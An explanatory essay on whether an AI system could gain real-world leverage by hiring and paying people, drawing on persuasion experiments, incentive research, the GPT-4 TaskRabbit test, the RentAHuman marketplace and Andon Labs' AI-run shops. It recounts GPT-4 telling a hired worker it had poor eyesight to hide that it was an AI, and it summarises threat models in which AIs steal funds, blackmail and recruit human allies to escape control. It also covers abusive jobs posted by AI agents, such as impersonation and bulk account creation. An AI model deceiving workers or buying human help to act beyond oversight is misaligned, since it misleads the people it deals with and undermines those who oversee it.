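# Paying and hiring people as an alternative to persuading them for AI leverage

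## What does it mean for an AI to pay people instead of persuading them?

An AI system could get people to act on its behalf by paying them. It would offer money for a piece of work, and someone would accept and do the work, perhaps without caring what it was for. People make such deals every day. Movers, for example, will carry a piano whether or not they agree with the customer's decision to move. Transactional compliance means doing what someone asks because of a payment or a contract, rather than because one has come to share their view. Persuasion changes what a person believes or wants, and the person may then act on that change.

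This question is part of a wider debate about whether an AI system much more intelligent than people would gain power over them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the usual reason to think it would. He argues that abilities such as planning, learning and cooperating gave humans control over their environment, and that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit. But software needs either robots or people to do physical tasks such as moving a crate or signing for a delivery, so much of the argument depends on how an AI system would get people to help.

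### Doubts about persuasion

Many writers say an AI would get people to act for it by persuading them. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes an AI that does great damage without a robotic body, by manipulating human minds. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a longer paper he wrote with colleagues, gives an example that is already partly a bargain, in which an AI persuades a dictator to further its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages.

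Doubters think there is a limit to persuasion that more intelligence will not raise very far. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that people are often hard to win over to a new ethical or political belief even when they can think of no counterargument. The online essay *levels of superpersuasion* draws a comparison with early cinema, when a grainy film of an approaching train made audiences crouch in their seats. Better film technology never made audiences run for the exits, because they knew they were watching a film. Likewise, someone who knows they are talking to a machine can close the laptop. The opposing essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that an AI would not need to be irresistible, since the leading systems already reach almost a billion people through their chat interfaces and gifted humans have often brought down political orders.

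Recent experiments have weakened the case for a low ceiling on AI persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several classes of human persuader in text conversations with 6,923 people. One class was 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still moved people's agreement with a policy 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

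In the last of the four experiments, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some had first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, some with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, and some with an AI about a neutral topic. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised giving by 21.3 pence per participant, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. So persuasion can affect donations as well as opinions. The sums were small, though, and when the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any influence from either the AI or the canvassers.

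Doubters also point out that people can change their opinions without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to get participants to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare, with their own names and e-mail addresses. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that won most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, both statistically indistinguishable from zero. In these experiments, an AI's skill at changing opinions was a poor guide to its skill at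 getting people to act, though so few data points could hide a moderate link.

In the petition experiments, opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. The AI mostly got sympathisers to act. An employer who needs help from strangers with no sympathy for the project would ordinarily pay them wages. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to persuading people to act may be getting them to engage at all, and the researchers in both studies had secured their participants' attention by paying them to take part.

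### The reply: buying the behaviour

An AI with money can get a server rented or a form filed by making an offer that someone will accept, regardless of how persuasive it is. Some sceptics predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. Hiring people does not require that ability, because payment can make the task serve their interest. For example, the debaters in the persuasion experiments earned £30 an hour plus bonuses to argue for policies they had chosen by vote as the ones they could argue most persuasively, whether or not they agreed with them.

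The idea is some years old, but it usually appears as one item in a list of tactics. In an extract from his book *The Precipice*, which Nautilus published as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines an AI that takes money from hacked bank accounts. It then gains human helpers through blackmail, propaganda "or just paying them with its stolen money". Ord concludes that an AI able to entice or coerce people does not need robots.

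Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a similar scenario in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. His AIs are no cleverer than skilled humans, but he estimates that the computing power used to train the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies make money, for instance by trading in financial markets, and recruit human allies to rent servers and hold property for them. They win over these allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and sincere promises to treat their helpers better once the AIs are in charge.

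Wages are not on that list, but Karnofsky does imagine AIs compensating their allies with valuable intellectual property and instructions for making a lot of money. A footnote adds that an AI could sign an agreement digitally and send funds by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, if it found humans willing to deal with it. The promise of better treatment is also an offer of later compensation, though no court would enforce it. He calls this part of the essay "necessarily speculative" and offers no evidence about who would accept such offers or at what price.

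In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that an AI could get outside help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking" its users (*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*). They compare this to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, which shows that a person can direct others without being physically present. But a jailed boss usually has a known name, old associates outside and a reputation for punishing anyone who cheats him, while an AI that hires strangers over the internet may start with none of these.

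In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal scholar Joshua Krook (2026) argues that AI agents can persuade and deceive people as chatbots can, with the added advantage that they can offer money. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. A user has to supply card details or account logins, and the agent can then message workers on an online labour platform, give them instructions and pay them. AI agents have already advertised for workers and hired them in this way. Krook also stresses that the people who end up doing the work may not know what it is for.

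### Principals, prices and escrow

In economics, the principal is the party that wants an act done and pays for it, such as a landlord who hires someone to let a flat. Here the principal may be a person, an organisation or an AI. Economists call the party who is paid the agent, but "hired person" is clearer because "agent" now also means a type of software. An AI agent can have both roles at once, as in Krook's picture, where it acts for a human user and is the principal of a worker. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting a hired person to serve the principal when their interests differ and the principal cannot fully see the person's effort or honesty.

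A person's reservation price is the lowest payment they will accept to do something. Someone who would turn down £8 to walk a neighbour's dog but would do it for £10 has a reservation price between £8 and £10. It depends on the time and effort involved, how distasteful or risky the task is, and what else the person could be doing.

The worker's decision also depends on whether they expect to be paid. Let *r* be the worker's reservation price when payment is certain, *w* the payment on offer, and *p* the worker's estimate of the probability that the principal will pay. Ignoring risk aversion, the worker accepts when *p* × *w* is at least *r*. If *r* is £10 and the worker thinks an anonymous principal has only a 50% chance of paying, the principal has to offer £20. The principal benefits only if *w* plus the cost of checking the work is less than the value of the act. An AI could combine persuasion,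 which lowers *r* (to zero for a volunteer), with payment, which raises *w*.

Escrow can raise *p*. A third party holds the money and releases it when the agreed work is accepted, so the worker can see that the funds exist and the principal doesn't risk paying in advance for work that is never done. Somebody still has to decide whether the work is complete. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents post jobs for people, releases escrow payments when the task is complete, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026).

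### Four forms of payment

The simplest arrangement is a single task that ends with payment. Krook quotes a RentAHuman posting from February 2026 in which an AI agent asked for someone to meet its user, David, at the door of a Barcelona club at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Neither side needs to know much about the other, and a principal who hires the wrong person loses only the price of one errand.

A continuing job is a series of tasks for the same principal, such as a bookkeeper's monthly work on a café's accounts. This helps the principal because the bookkeeper gets better at the work and could lose future income by cheating. But the bookkeeper also has months to notice anything odd about the café.

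A bribe pays someone to breach a duty they owe to a third party. A householder who pays a building inspector to pass faulty wiring is buying a decision the inspector was supposed to make for the public. The price has to cover the risk of dismissal or prosecution as well as the inspector's time, and an inspector who refuses may report the offer.

An unwitting participant is a hired person who does not know what the work is for. For example, a taxi driver might take a woman to a restaurant without knowing that her friends have secretly arranged a birthday party there and that the ride is part of their plan. A person can be unwitting in a single task or a continuing job, and to different degrees, since many ordinary employees have only a vague idea of what their work contributes to. This ignorance matters because people set a reservation price for the task as they understand it, so the driver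 charges only for a taxi ride.

### Five conditions

For payment to give an AI real leverage, five things have to hold together. Later sections test each of them.

1. The AI has money that it can spend. Earning or receiving money is not enough if the AI cannot hold and transfer it. The scenarios differ on the source: Krook's AI agent uses its owner's card, Ord's steals and Karnofsky's trades. Know-your-customer checks, the identity checks that banks, exchanges and some platforms must make before they serve a client, stand in the way of some of these routes.
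2. It can reach people who might do the work. Labour platforms and messaging services make this cheap, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that verification systems control access to many digital platforms, and they expect such controls to tighten as AI grows more powerful.
3. People accept at a price that the AI can afford. Nobody doubts this for a can of Pepsi. The open question is how steeply reservation prices rise, and how many people refuse at any price, once the act is harmful or illegal.
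4. It can tell whether the work was done. A hired person can lend an AI eyes, ears and even a sense of smell, as Krook observes, but the report then comes from somebody who gets paid if the report is good.
5. The arrangement stays secret or lawful for long enough. Lawful work may need no secrecy at all. For anything else, each person the AI approaches could tell someone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises this problem for persuasion, where a failed attempt may leak part of the plan, and a rejected job offer can do the same.

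Exceeding one condition can sometimes make up for falling short on another. For example, a rich principal can pay extra for silence or hire a second person to check on the first. All the conditions become harder to meet as the work becomes more illicit. A bribe costs more than an honest errand, and neither party can take a dispute over it to court. The Pepsi errand met every condition easily, partly because David would be at the door and could check whether the can was cold, which is difficult for software.

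## Does payment work without changing what people believe?

A printer can produce leaflets for a political party he votes against. He doesn't have to agree with them, and in that sense payment does replace persuasion. But he won't print them unless he believes that the party will pay the bill, that the leaflets are what they appear to be and not, say, a forgery of a rival party's material, and that he can live with any remaining risk, such as a libel claim.

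These are beliefs about the deal, and someone can hold all of them while disliking everything the principal stands for. The beliefs can also be false. If the party lies about the leaflets and the printer believes it, he will print them. So a principal who pays still has to convince the hired person of something, though usually something more modest than a political opinion.

Under this rule, a worker accepts a job when *p* × *w* is at least *r*. Here *p* is the printer's confidence that the money will come, and his view of the task and its risks affects *r*. But the rule oversimplifies by treating the wage *w* as separate from the worker's beliefs, when people often use the wage to judge what kind of job it is.

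### What a high offer signals

A large payment can make people suspicious of a task. A stranger's offer of £20 to drive a suitcase across town sounds like an errand, but if the offer were £2,000, most people would want to know what is in the suitcase.

Cryder, London and colleagues (2010), in *Informative inducement*, tested whether people reason this way about research studies that might be risky. In three experiments in 2007 and 2008, they varied the payment offered for joining a study. Participants came from either a nationwide online sample or a city in the north-eastern United States. Higher payments made people more willing to take part, but also made them rate the study as riskier and spend longer viewing information about the risks. When the third experiment made the link between payment and risk explicit, the relationship between pay and perceived risk grew stronger.

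Research guidelines usually forbid paying people extra for risk, but the participants assumed, with some reason, that pay was linked to risk. *When money talks* cites a survey in which around a third of research institutes said they used expected risk as a rule of thumb for setting pay, while 87% said they paid for participants' time. It also warns that payments vary widely between trials and are probably not a very reliable guide to risk, and that studies disagree about whether people use them that way.

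People may also need time to think before a large payment makes them careful. *Does incentivising pill-taking 'crowd out' risk-information processing?* describes a web-based experiment that offered some participants money for taking a pill. Those offered £1,000 spent about five minutes on the risk information, compared with 38 seconds for those offered nothing. When a second demand took up some of their attention, the £1,000 group spent less time on the information than the group with no offer, though they did not process it any worse.

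A higher offer can therefore raise a person's reservation price, the lowest payment they will accept. Suppose someone would normally deliver a sealed box for £40. If an offer of £200 makes them suspicious enough to want £150, they still accept. If it makes them want £300, they refuse, although they might have accepted £50. Cryder and colleagues' results resemble the first case, since higher pay made more people willing to take part despite the extra worry. But they asked about research studies, which usually have a known institution behind them, unlike a stranger's request to deliver a sealed box.

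### When an offer makes people less willing

Economists have generally assumed that payment adds to people's existing willingness to act. In 1970 Richard Titmuss challenged this, claiming that paying blood donors undermines their sense of civic duty and makes them less willing to give. Researchers now call this effect crowding-out.

The best-known evidence that offering payment can reduce people's willingness comes from Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*. In the early 1990s, when Switzerland was deciding where to put its nuclear waste, they went door to door asking people whether they would accept a dump in their community. About half said yes, even though people generally thought a dump could be dangerous and would lower the value of their homes, according to Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013). When the researchers added an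 offer of compensation, acceptance fell, regardless of the amount. It dropped from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 residents and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

These were answers to an interviewer, and no money changed hands. Some residents may have been holding out for more, or may not have wanted to look as if their consent was for sale. Those who meant their answer may have felt that the money turned a civic duty into a sale, as Titmuss would have predicted, or that it made the dump look more dangerous. The economist David Huffman notes that in many explanations of crowding-out, people treat the offer as a clue to something the person making it knows and they don't. On that reading, the Swiss residents reacted much as Cryder and colleagues' participants did, except that here the suspicion outweighed the money.

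Americans facing a similar decision also cared about more than money. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 people in Nevada about a planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. Annual rebates of $1,000 or $3,000 did not significantly reduce opposition, though they didn't increase it, as payment had in Switzerland. People's willingness to accept the repository depended on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was, which depended partly on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the site safely. Earning that trust might have reduced opposition more than raising the rebate.

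Money can also reduce effort on a task that doesn't burden anyone's neighbourhood. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 60 shekels each for turning up and then set them a 50-question reasoning test. The 40 students who earned nothing more for correct answers averaged 28.4 correct. Those paid 0.1 shekels per correct answer averaged 23.1, while the groups paid 1 and 3 shekels averaged 34.7 and 34.1. Much of the drop at 0.1 shekels came from students who hardly tried. Eleven of them scored below 16, compared with six in the group with no extra pay. Without these low scorers, the gap between the two groups was small and no longer statistically significant.

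The same researchers found a similar pattern among 90 pairs of high-school students collecting door to door for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs on a 1% commission collected 154, and pairs on a 10% commission collected 219. In both experiments the drop from no pay to low pay was significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The mistake is also easy for a principal to make. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer a test-taker gave, and let them choose whether to give the test-taker a tenth of it. Forty-six chose to pay, although test-takers paid at that rate got fewer answers right on average than those paid nothing.

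In the test, the larger payment of 1 shekel per answer produced better results than no extra pay. In the charity collection, a 10% commission only brought the pairs back to roughly what they collected unpaid. In the Swiss survey, none of the sums offered restored support. Money seems to work best for chores that people would do only for the pay. Where people feel a duty or fear for their neighbours, a higher offer may just look like a bigger attempt to buy them off.

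Money also can't crowd out goodwill that doesn't exist. Hardly anyone would tidy a stranger's spreadsheet for free, so a wage for doing it has little goodwill to displace. *The Limits of Inconspicuous Incentives* (2022) summarises earlier research as showing that incentives generally change behaviour, except when money displaces people's own motives or seems inappropriately large or small. An AI hiring strangers for dull work would rarely displace such motives. The risk would be greater if it offered a token sum to people who already sympathised with it, such as campaign volunteers.

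### What people believe after the offer

Payment might also change people's minds after they have done the work. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of having inconsistent thoughts, such as after acting against one's own opinion. According to the theory that the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957, people try to relieve this discomfort, often by changing the opinion. In 1959 he and Carlsmith ran one of the first experiments in which people acted against their attitudes for either a small or a large reward. The theory predicts that people are more likely to change their opinion after a small reward, because a large one gives them a good enough reason for what they did. If so, a badly paid printer is more likely than a well-paid one to end up supporting the party.

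Later researchers mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay, because an instruction can serve as an excuse just as a large reward can. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated this version with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. Some students wrote arguments for an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition at their own university, after being reminded that they could refuse. Others were simply told to write such arguments, and a comparison group wrote about other policies.

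The reminder did make students feel freer, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. On a nine-point scale, students who got the reminder moved 1.00 point towards the policy, those with the plain instruction moved 0.97, and the comparison group moved 0.47. Writing the arguments therefore shifted opinions by about half a point, and the writers were still firmly opposed afterwards, at around 2.6 out of 9. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out that the writers had simply persuaded themselves while thinking of reasons.

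Because the study wasn't about pay, it doesn't directly test the 1959 finding, but it weakens the case for expecting low pay to change people's beliefs. *When Replication Fails* (2024), the researchers' reply to commentaries, adds that small samples are a widespread problem in dissonance research. The more solid result for a principal is that producing arguments can slightly shift the views of the person who produces them. Someone who writes advocacy for an AI might therefore drift slightly towards its view, but this effect wouldn't apply to work such as carrying a crate, which involves no arguments.

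Money can also affect beliefs earlier, while people are still deciding. Many countries limit payments for egg donation or joining clinical trials, partly because regulators fear that a large sum will stop people from weighing the risks properly. Ambuehl (2024) tested this in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* by offering 671 American undergraduates either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, such as mealworms and mole crickets. Most first chose between a video on why they might want to eat insects and one on why they might not. The higher payment raised the share choosing the encouraging video from 81.2% to 88.7%.

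It also raised willingness to eat the insects from 38% to 71% among students who could pick a video, and from 36% to 59% among those who had no videos. This fits the idea that people used the videos to talk themselves into it, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Five students, all in the $30 group, accepted and then refused to swallow the insects, and had to pay a $20 penalty.

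In a second experiment, 58 students in Germany decided whether to accept a payment of €20 to €80 for taking a 50% risk of losing €100. Before deciding, each chose one of two computerised advisers. The "Bold Advisor" always recommended the gamble when it was safe, but also recommended it half the time when it was not, so its approval meant a two-in-three chance of success. The "Cautious Advisor" made the opposite error. Students chose the bold one 29.7% of the time at payments of €30 or less, and 47.4% of the time at €70 or more. Their average estimate of the chance of success rose from 48.9% to 56.6%, when it should have stayed at 50%.

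People can look for encouragement without deceiving themselves. When the pay is high, turning down a good deal costs them more than accepting a bad one, so even a perfectly rational person would favour sources that help them avoid wrongly refusing. The students' estimates show that they were not perfectly rational, but higher pay did not make their decisions much worse. In the main analysis of the insect experiment, about a fifth of choices in the $3 group left students worse off by their own later valuation, compared with just under a tenth in the $30 group.

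Cryder and colleagues found that high pay makes people warier, and Ambuehl found that it makes them look for encouragement to accept. The results may differ because Ambuehl's students knew that chance had decided which of two sums they were offered, so $30 was no evidence that the insects were especially nasty. People who get a real job offer have no such assurance. A high wage will probably make them suspicious and also give them a reason to set the suspicion aside.

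### How much persuasion a deal still needs

How much convincing a principal has to do depends largely on how much of the deal people can check for themselves. A worker offered £10 to photograph a shop front, with the money already in escrow, knows the street and understands the task. They need almost no persuading, and most of the trust they need comes from the labour platform. The same is true of transcribing a recording or assembling furniture, as long as the pay is normal for the work. An AI with no talent for persuasion could hire people for these jobs.

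Paying someone still requires much more persuasion when the risk depends on something they can't see. Someone who rents a storage unit in their own name for an unknown client has to believe the client's account of what will go into it. Offering more money may not help, because a generous fee for such a simple favour is a reason to doubt the story. Some people may also refuse work that plainly harms others, even when they believe everything the principal has told them.

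A principal who hides a job's purpose doesn't have to persuade the worker to agree with it, but does have to keep the cover story believable. A sentence or two may be enough for a single delivery, but the café's bookkeeper would need a story that stays believable for months.

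## Do AI systems already hire people?

AI systems have already hired people, both for single tasks and for ongoing jobs. In the best-documented cases, though, a person told the AI to hire someone and supplied the money, and often also an account or a legal employer. How much these cases show about an AI acting alone depends on what people left for it to do.

### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known early case comes from a safety test of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. ARC Evals, a research group that later became METR, was testing early versions for dangerous abilities. One obstacle for the model was the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from software. The evaluators told GPT-4 to hire someone to open an account for it with a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, they also gave it a login for TaskRabbit, a website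 where people hire others for odd jobs, along with a false name, Mary Brown, and the details of a debit card with $250 on it.

GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker from the site's list. It couldn't operate a web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it instructed and described the resulting pages to it in text. The worker had the account ready about 15 minutes after he and GPT-4 started chatting. But when GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA. It planned to give the puzzle to another copy of itself, which couldn't have seen the images either. The researcher deleted this reasoning and wrote instead that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 went back to him.

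The worker solved one puzzle, and the site then presented a second. He asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse, and it told him that a vision impairment made the images hard to see. He solved the second puzzle too. GPT-4 gave him five stars and a 10% tip on a bill of $28.64, but by the time it returned to the login page, the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher ended the test to avoid troubling the worker further.

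People chose the goal, supplied the money and the false name, operated the browser and provided one crucial idea. GPT-4 wrote the job description and the messages, including the lie that it had poor eyesight. The published transcript contains no instruction to tell that lie, although GPT-4 was already using a name that the evaluators had invented.

The worker had agreed to the job and done most of it before he asked his question, so the lie protected a deal he was starting to doubt rather than persuading him to accept it. Nobody knows whether he would have stopped if GPT-4 had admitted it was an AI.

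### A marketplace built for AI employers

On RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, an AI agent can hire people without a researcher operating the site for it. The agent can connect through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools. It can then search for workers by location, skill and hourly rate, post a job and release the payment.

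The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes some of the platform's first offers. An AI called Symbient offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". Another poster wanted photographs of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing", at $5 each. A third needed someone to collect a registered package from a post office. The Decoder suspected that the whole platform was a gimmick.

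Workers signed up much faster than employers. Early on, the site displayed more than 160,000 people for hire and only 81 AI agents posting jobs, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*. RentAHuman has since claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its home page. But a profile shows only that somebody signed up, and the home page doesn't give how many jobs workers have finished or been paid for.

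*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, a preprint by two independent researchers, Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, gives the most detailed look at the jobs. On 20 February 2026 they collected all 303 postings then public on the site. Pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. A single posting could seek hundreds of workers, so the postings offered 12,049 places in total. More than half of the postings dated from the site's first five days, so the sample mostly reflects the excitement of the launch.

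### Was an AI doing the posting?

An identifier on each posting showed how the poster had connected to the site. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 204 postings came through the ordinary website, 52 through the API and 47 through the Model Context Protocol. They call the last two channels programmatic. These account for 99 postings, or 32.7% of the total.

A programmatic posting shows that software submitted the job, but not that an AI decided to offer it. A person could write a short script that posts the same job every minute, with no AI involved. Someone could also tell an AI assistant exactly what job to post and how much to pay, so that the assistant only fills in the form.

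The count can also miss AI agents, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary visitor. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore treat 32.7% as a minimum for automated posting. But people could have directed some or all of the 99 postings, so the figure isn't a minimum for postings by an AI acting on its own.

The postings showed further signs of automation. Among programmatic postings, 41.8% followed the previous one within a minute, compared with 16.7% of those made on the website. One account, which used the display name "Claude" among others, posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some postings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a person writing by hand would be unlikely to make. These are good signs that software wrote or sent the postings, but they give little evidence of who wanted the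 work done.

Workers had even less information about who was hiring them, because the site labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 programmatic ones. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a later analysis by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, who found that 676 of 779 listings carried the label "human" and only 72 named an agent or bot as the poster. He warned that nobody can verify the labels from public data. If the site was still labelling programmatic postings as it had in February, many of the 676 could have come from software.

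RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents". Liteplo has an incentive to present his site as a place where AIs do the hiring, so his admission that people are behind most of the jobs is more convincing than an outsider's guess.

### Dubious jobs on the site

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 postings separately and marked those that could be used for abuse. They agreed closely and sorted the marked postings into six classes.

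| Type of job | Postings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts in bulk | 8 | $13 | Opening new e-mail accounts |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Checking places and facts | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Inflating social media accounts | 5 | $1 | Following a page, with 500 places on offer |
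| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assistance with one-time passwords |
| Referral bonuses | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a poster's link |

Some of these jobs are clearly dishonest from the posting alone. The job in the interview posting was to act as another person throughout the hiring process and then in daily team communications, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". A related posting from the same source drew 72 applications, and one of the account-creation postings drew 87. Many people were interested, although applying is easy and doesn't commit anyone to finishing the job.

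The largest class is much less alarming. Seven of its 12 postings came from an automated system called GroundAssist, which asked workers to phone an organisation and report the answer. Mehta and Deshkumar also marked the Barcelona Pepsi errand as security-relevant because the same kind of job could gather information for an attack or put a person at a chosen place at a chosen time, but this is true of most errands. Krook similarly argues that AI agents could commit physical crimes through the people they hire, which raises the separate question of who would be criminally liable.

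According to the preprint's summary, all six kinds of abuse are available for a median of $25 per worker, but that is the median for all the postings. The medians for the individual kinds range from $1 to $60. The six kinds include 35 postings, but the preprint's test of screening rules counts 51 abusive ones. Depending on which number is right, about 12% or 17% of the postings were suspect.

Those screening rules were simple checks for features such as mentions of creating accounts or requests to move the conversation to another service. Seven of them flagged 52 postings, only one of which Mehta and Deshkumar considered harmless. They saw no sign that RentAHuman was screening jobs at the time, so even crude rules would have been an improvement. But they wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 postings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. They also accept that a careful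 poster could get past the rules.

### How many people got paid?

Very few of the February postings led to a hire. The exact figures are uncertain because the text and tables of Mehta and Deshkumar's preprint disagree. The text gives 50,953 applications, but the table gives 29,953, the sum of its three channels. Even the lower figure averages about 100 applications per posting.

The text also states, apparently in error, that 295 of the 303 postings were wholly or partly filled. According to the next sentence, nine postings account for 194 of the 295, so 295 must be the number of places filled. That would be 2.4% of the 12,049 places, but the fill rate in the table is 0.8%, so almost every place stayed empty on either figure.

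One of the researchers tried the site as a worker. He applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted his application or paid him. Escrow did not protect him, because the obligation to pay begins only when the poster accepts a worker.

Mehta and Deshkumar think this happens often, noting that 35 of the 37 postings marked as completed showed no filled places. Posters may have taken the work and closed the job without paying, or they may have closed jobs that nobody had done. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reported in February that some jobs had attracted several applicants but had not been completed. One unpaid test is not enough to show which explanation is more common.

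Later research has not filled this gap. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 981 listings from 31 May 2026, all but one of them on RentAHuman. It examined what the listings required of workers, but not what workers did or earned.

In individual cases, people have completed work and been paid. In October 2026, someone earned $70 by standing in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The sign wasn't quite accurate, as Pérez Colomé found that Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist and doctoral student, had offered the job to try out the platform.

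In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The posting included an instruction not to block traffic but no explanation of what the video was for, so the worker was an unwitting participant. The video might have been for an art project, a test or a joke, and it is also unknown how much a person directed the task.

### Shops with an AI manager

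People have worked for an AI manager for much longer in businesses run by Andon Labs, a company that tests what AI agents can do in the real world. Its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, expects AIs to create a lot of economic value but to be "bottlenecked by physical labor", and his company has them hire people to do that work.

Andon Labs began with simpler businesses. In one, Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that reporters talked Claude into giving away its entire stock and that the business went bankrupt. Workers could persuade an AI employer with the same weakness to pay them for nothing.

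Andon Labs told Luna, an AI agent that also runs on Claude, to open a shop and make a profit, and gave it $100,000, internet access and a company credit card. The shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Luna chose the stock, hired contractors, advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants and hired staff. People at Andon Labs helped with harder tasks such as permits, but said they tried to stay out of the way.

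Luna hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026), while a part-time employee told Pirate Wires that he was one of three. The workers greet customers, restock shelves and make the shop "feel, well, human", according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

In the same month, the company opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. An Andon Labs employee told Euronews (2026) that Mona recognised that the café needed baristas, advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn, and interviewed applicants by phone. Fortune adds that the AI read the applicants' CVs and made the job offers without human help. Much of this account comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from publicity about how independent its agents are. Even so, the two businesses are stronger evidence than RentAHuman that an AI can handle hiring from the first advertisement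 to the job offer.

They are weaker evidence about whether people would accept a job from an AI with no company behind it. Andon Labs legally employs everyone Luna hires and guarantees their pay, so workers don't have to consider the legal standing of an AI employer. In the earlier rule, *p* (the worker's estimate of the chance of being paid) is close to 1 here only because a company has promised the wages.

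### Managing the people it hired

Both agents were worse at managing than at hiring. In the café's first week of stocktaking, Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the baristas put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

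Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales since it opened, while less than $5,000 remained of its original budget. The people hired were correcting their AI employer's mistakes, but an AI could not count on that from workers who wanted to take advantage of it.

In San Francisco, one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook with an attendance policy when Andon Labs asked about basic rules, but the handbook later dropped out of Luna's limited working memory. For months, Luna only gave the employee warnings and extra training. Luna also told employees not to worry about being late, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, which summarises a report in Time.

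In the summer of 2026 Luna decided to dismiss the employee, and news outlets called it the first firing by an AI boss. A person had steered the decision at nearly every step. Someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its policies and consider whether the employee should stay, and Luna first recommended a formal warning.

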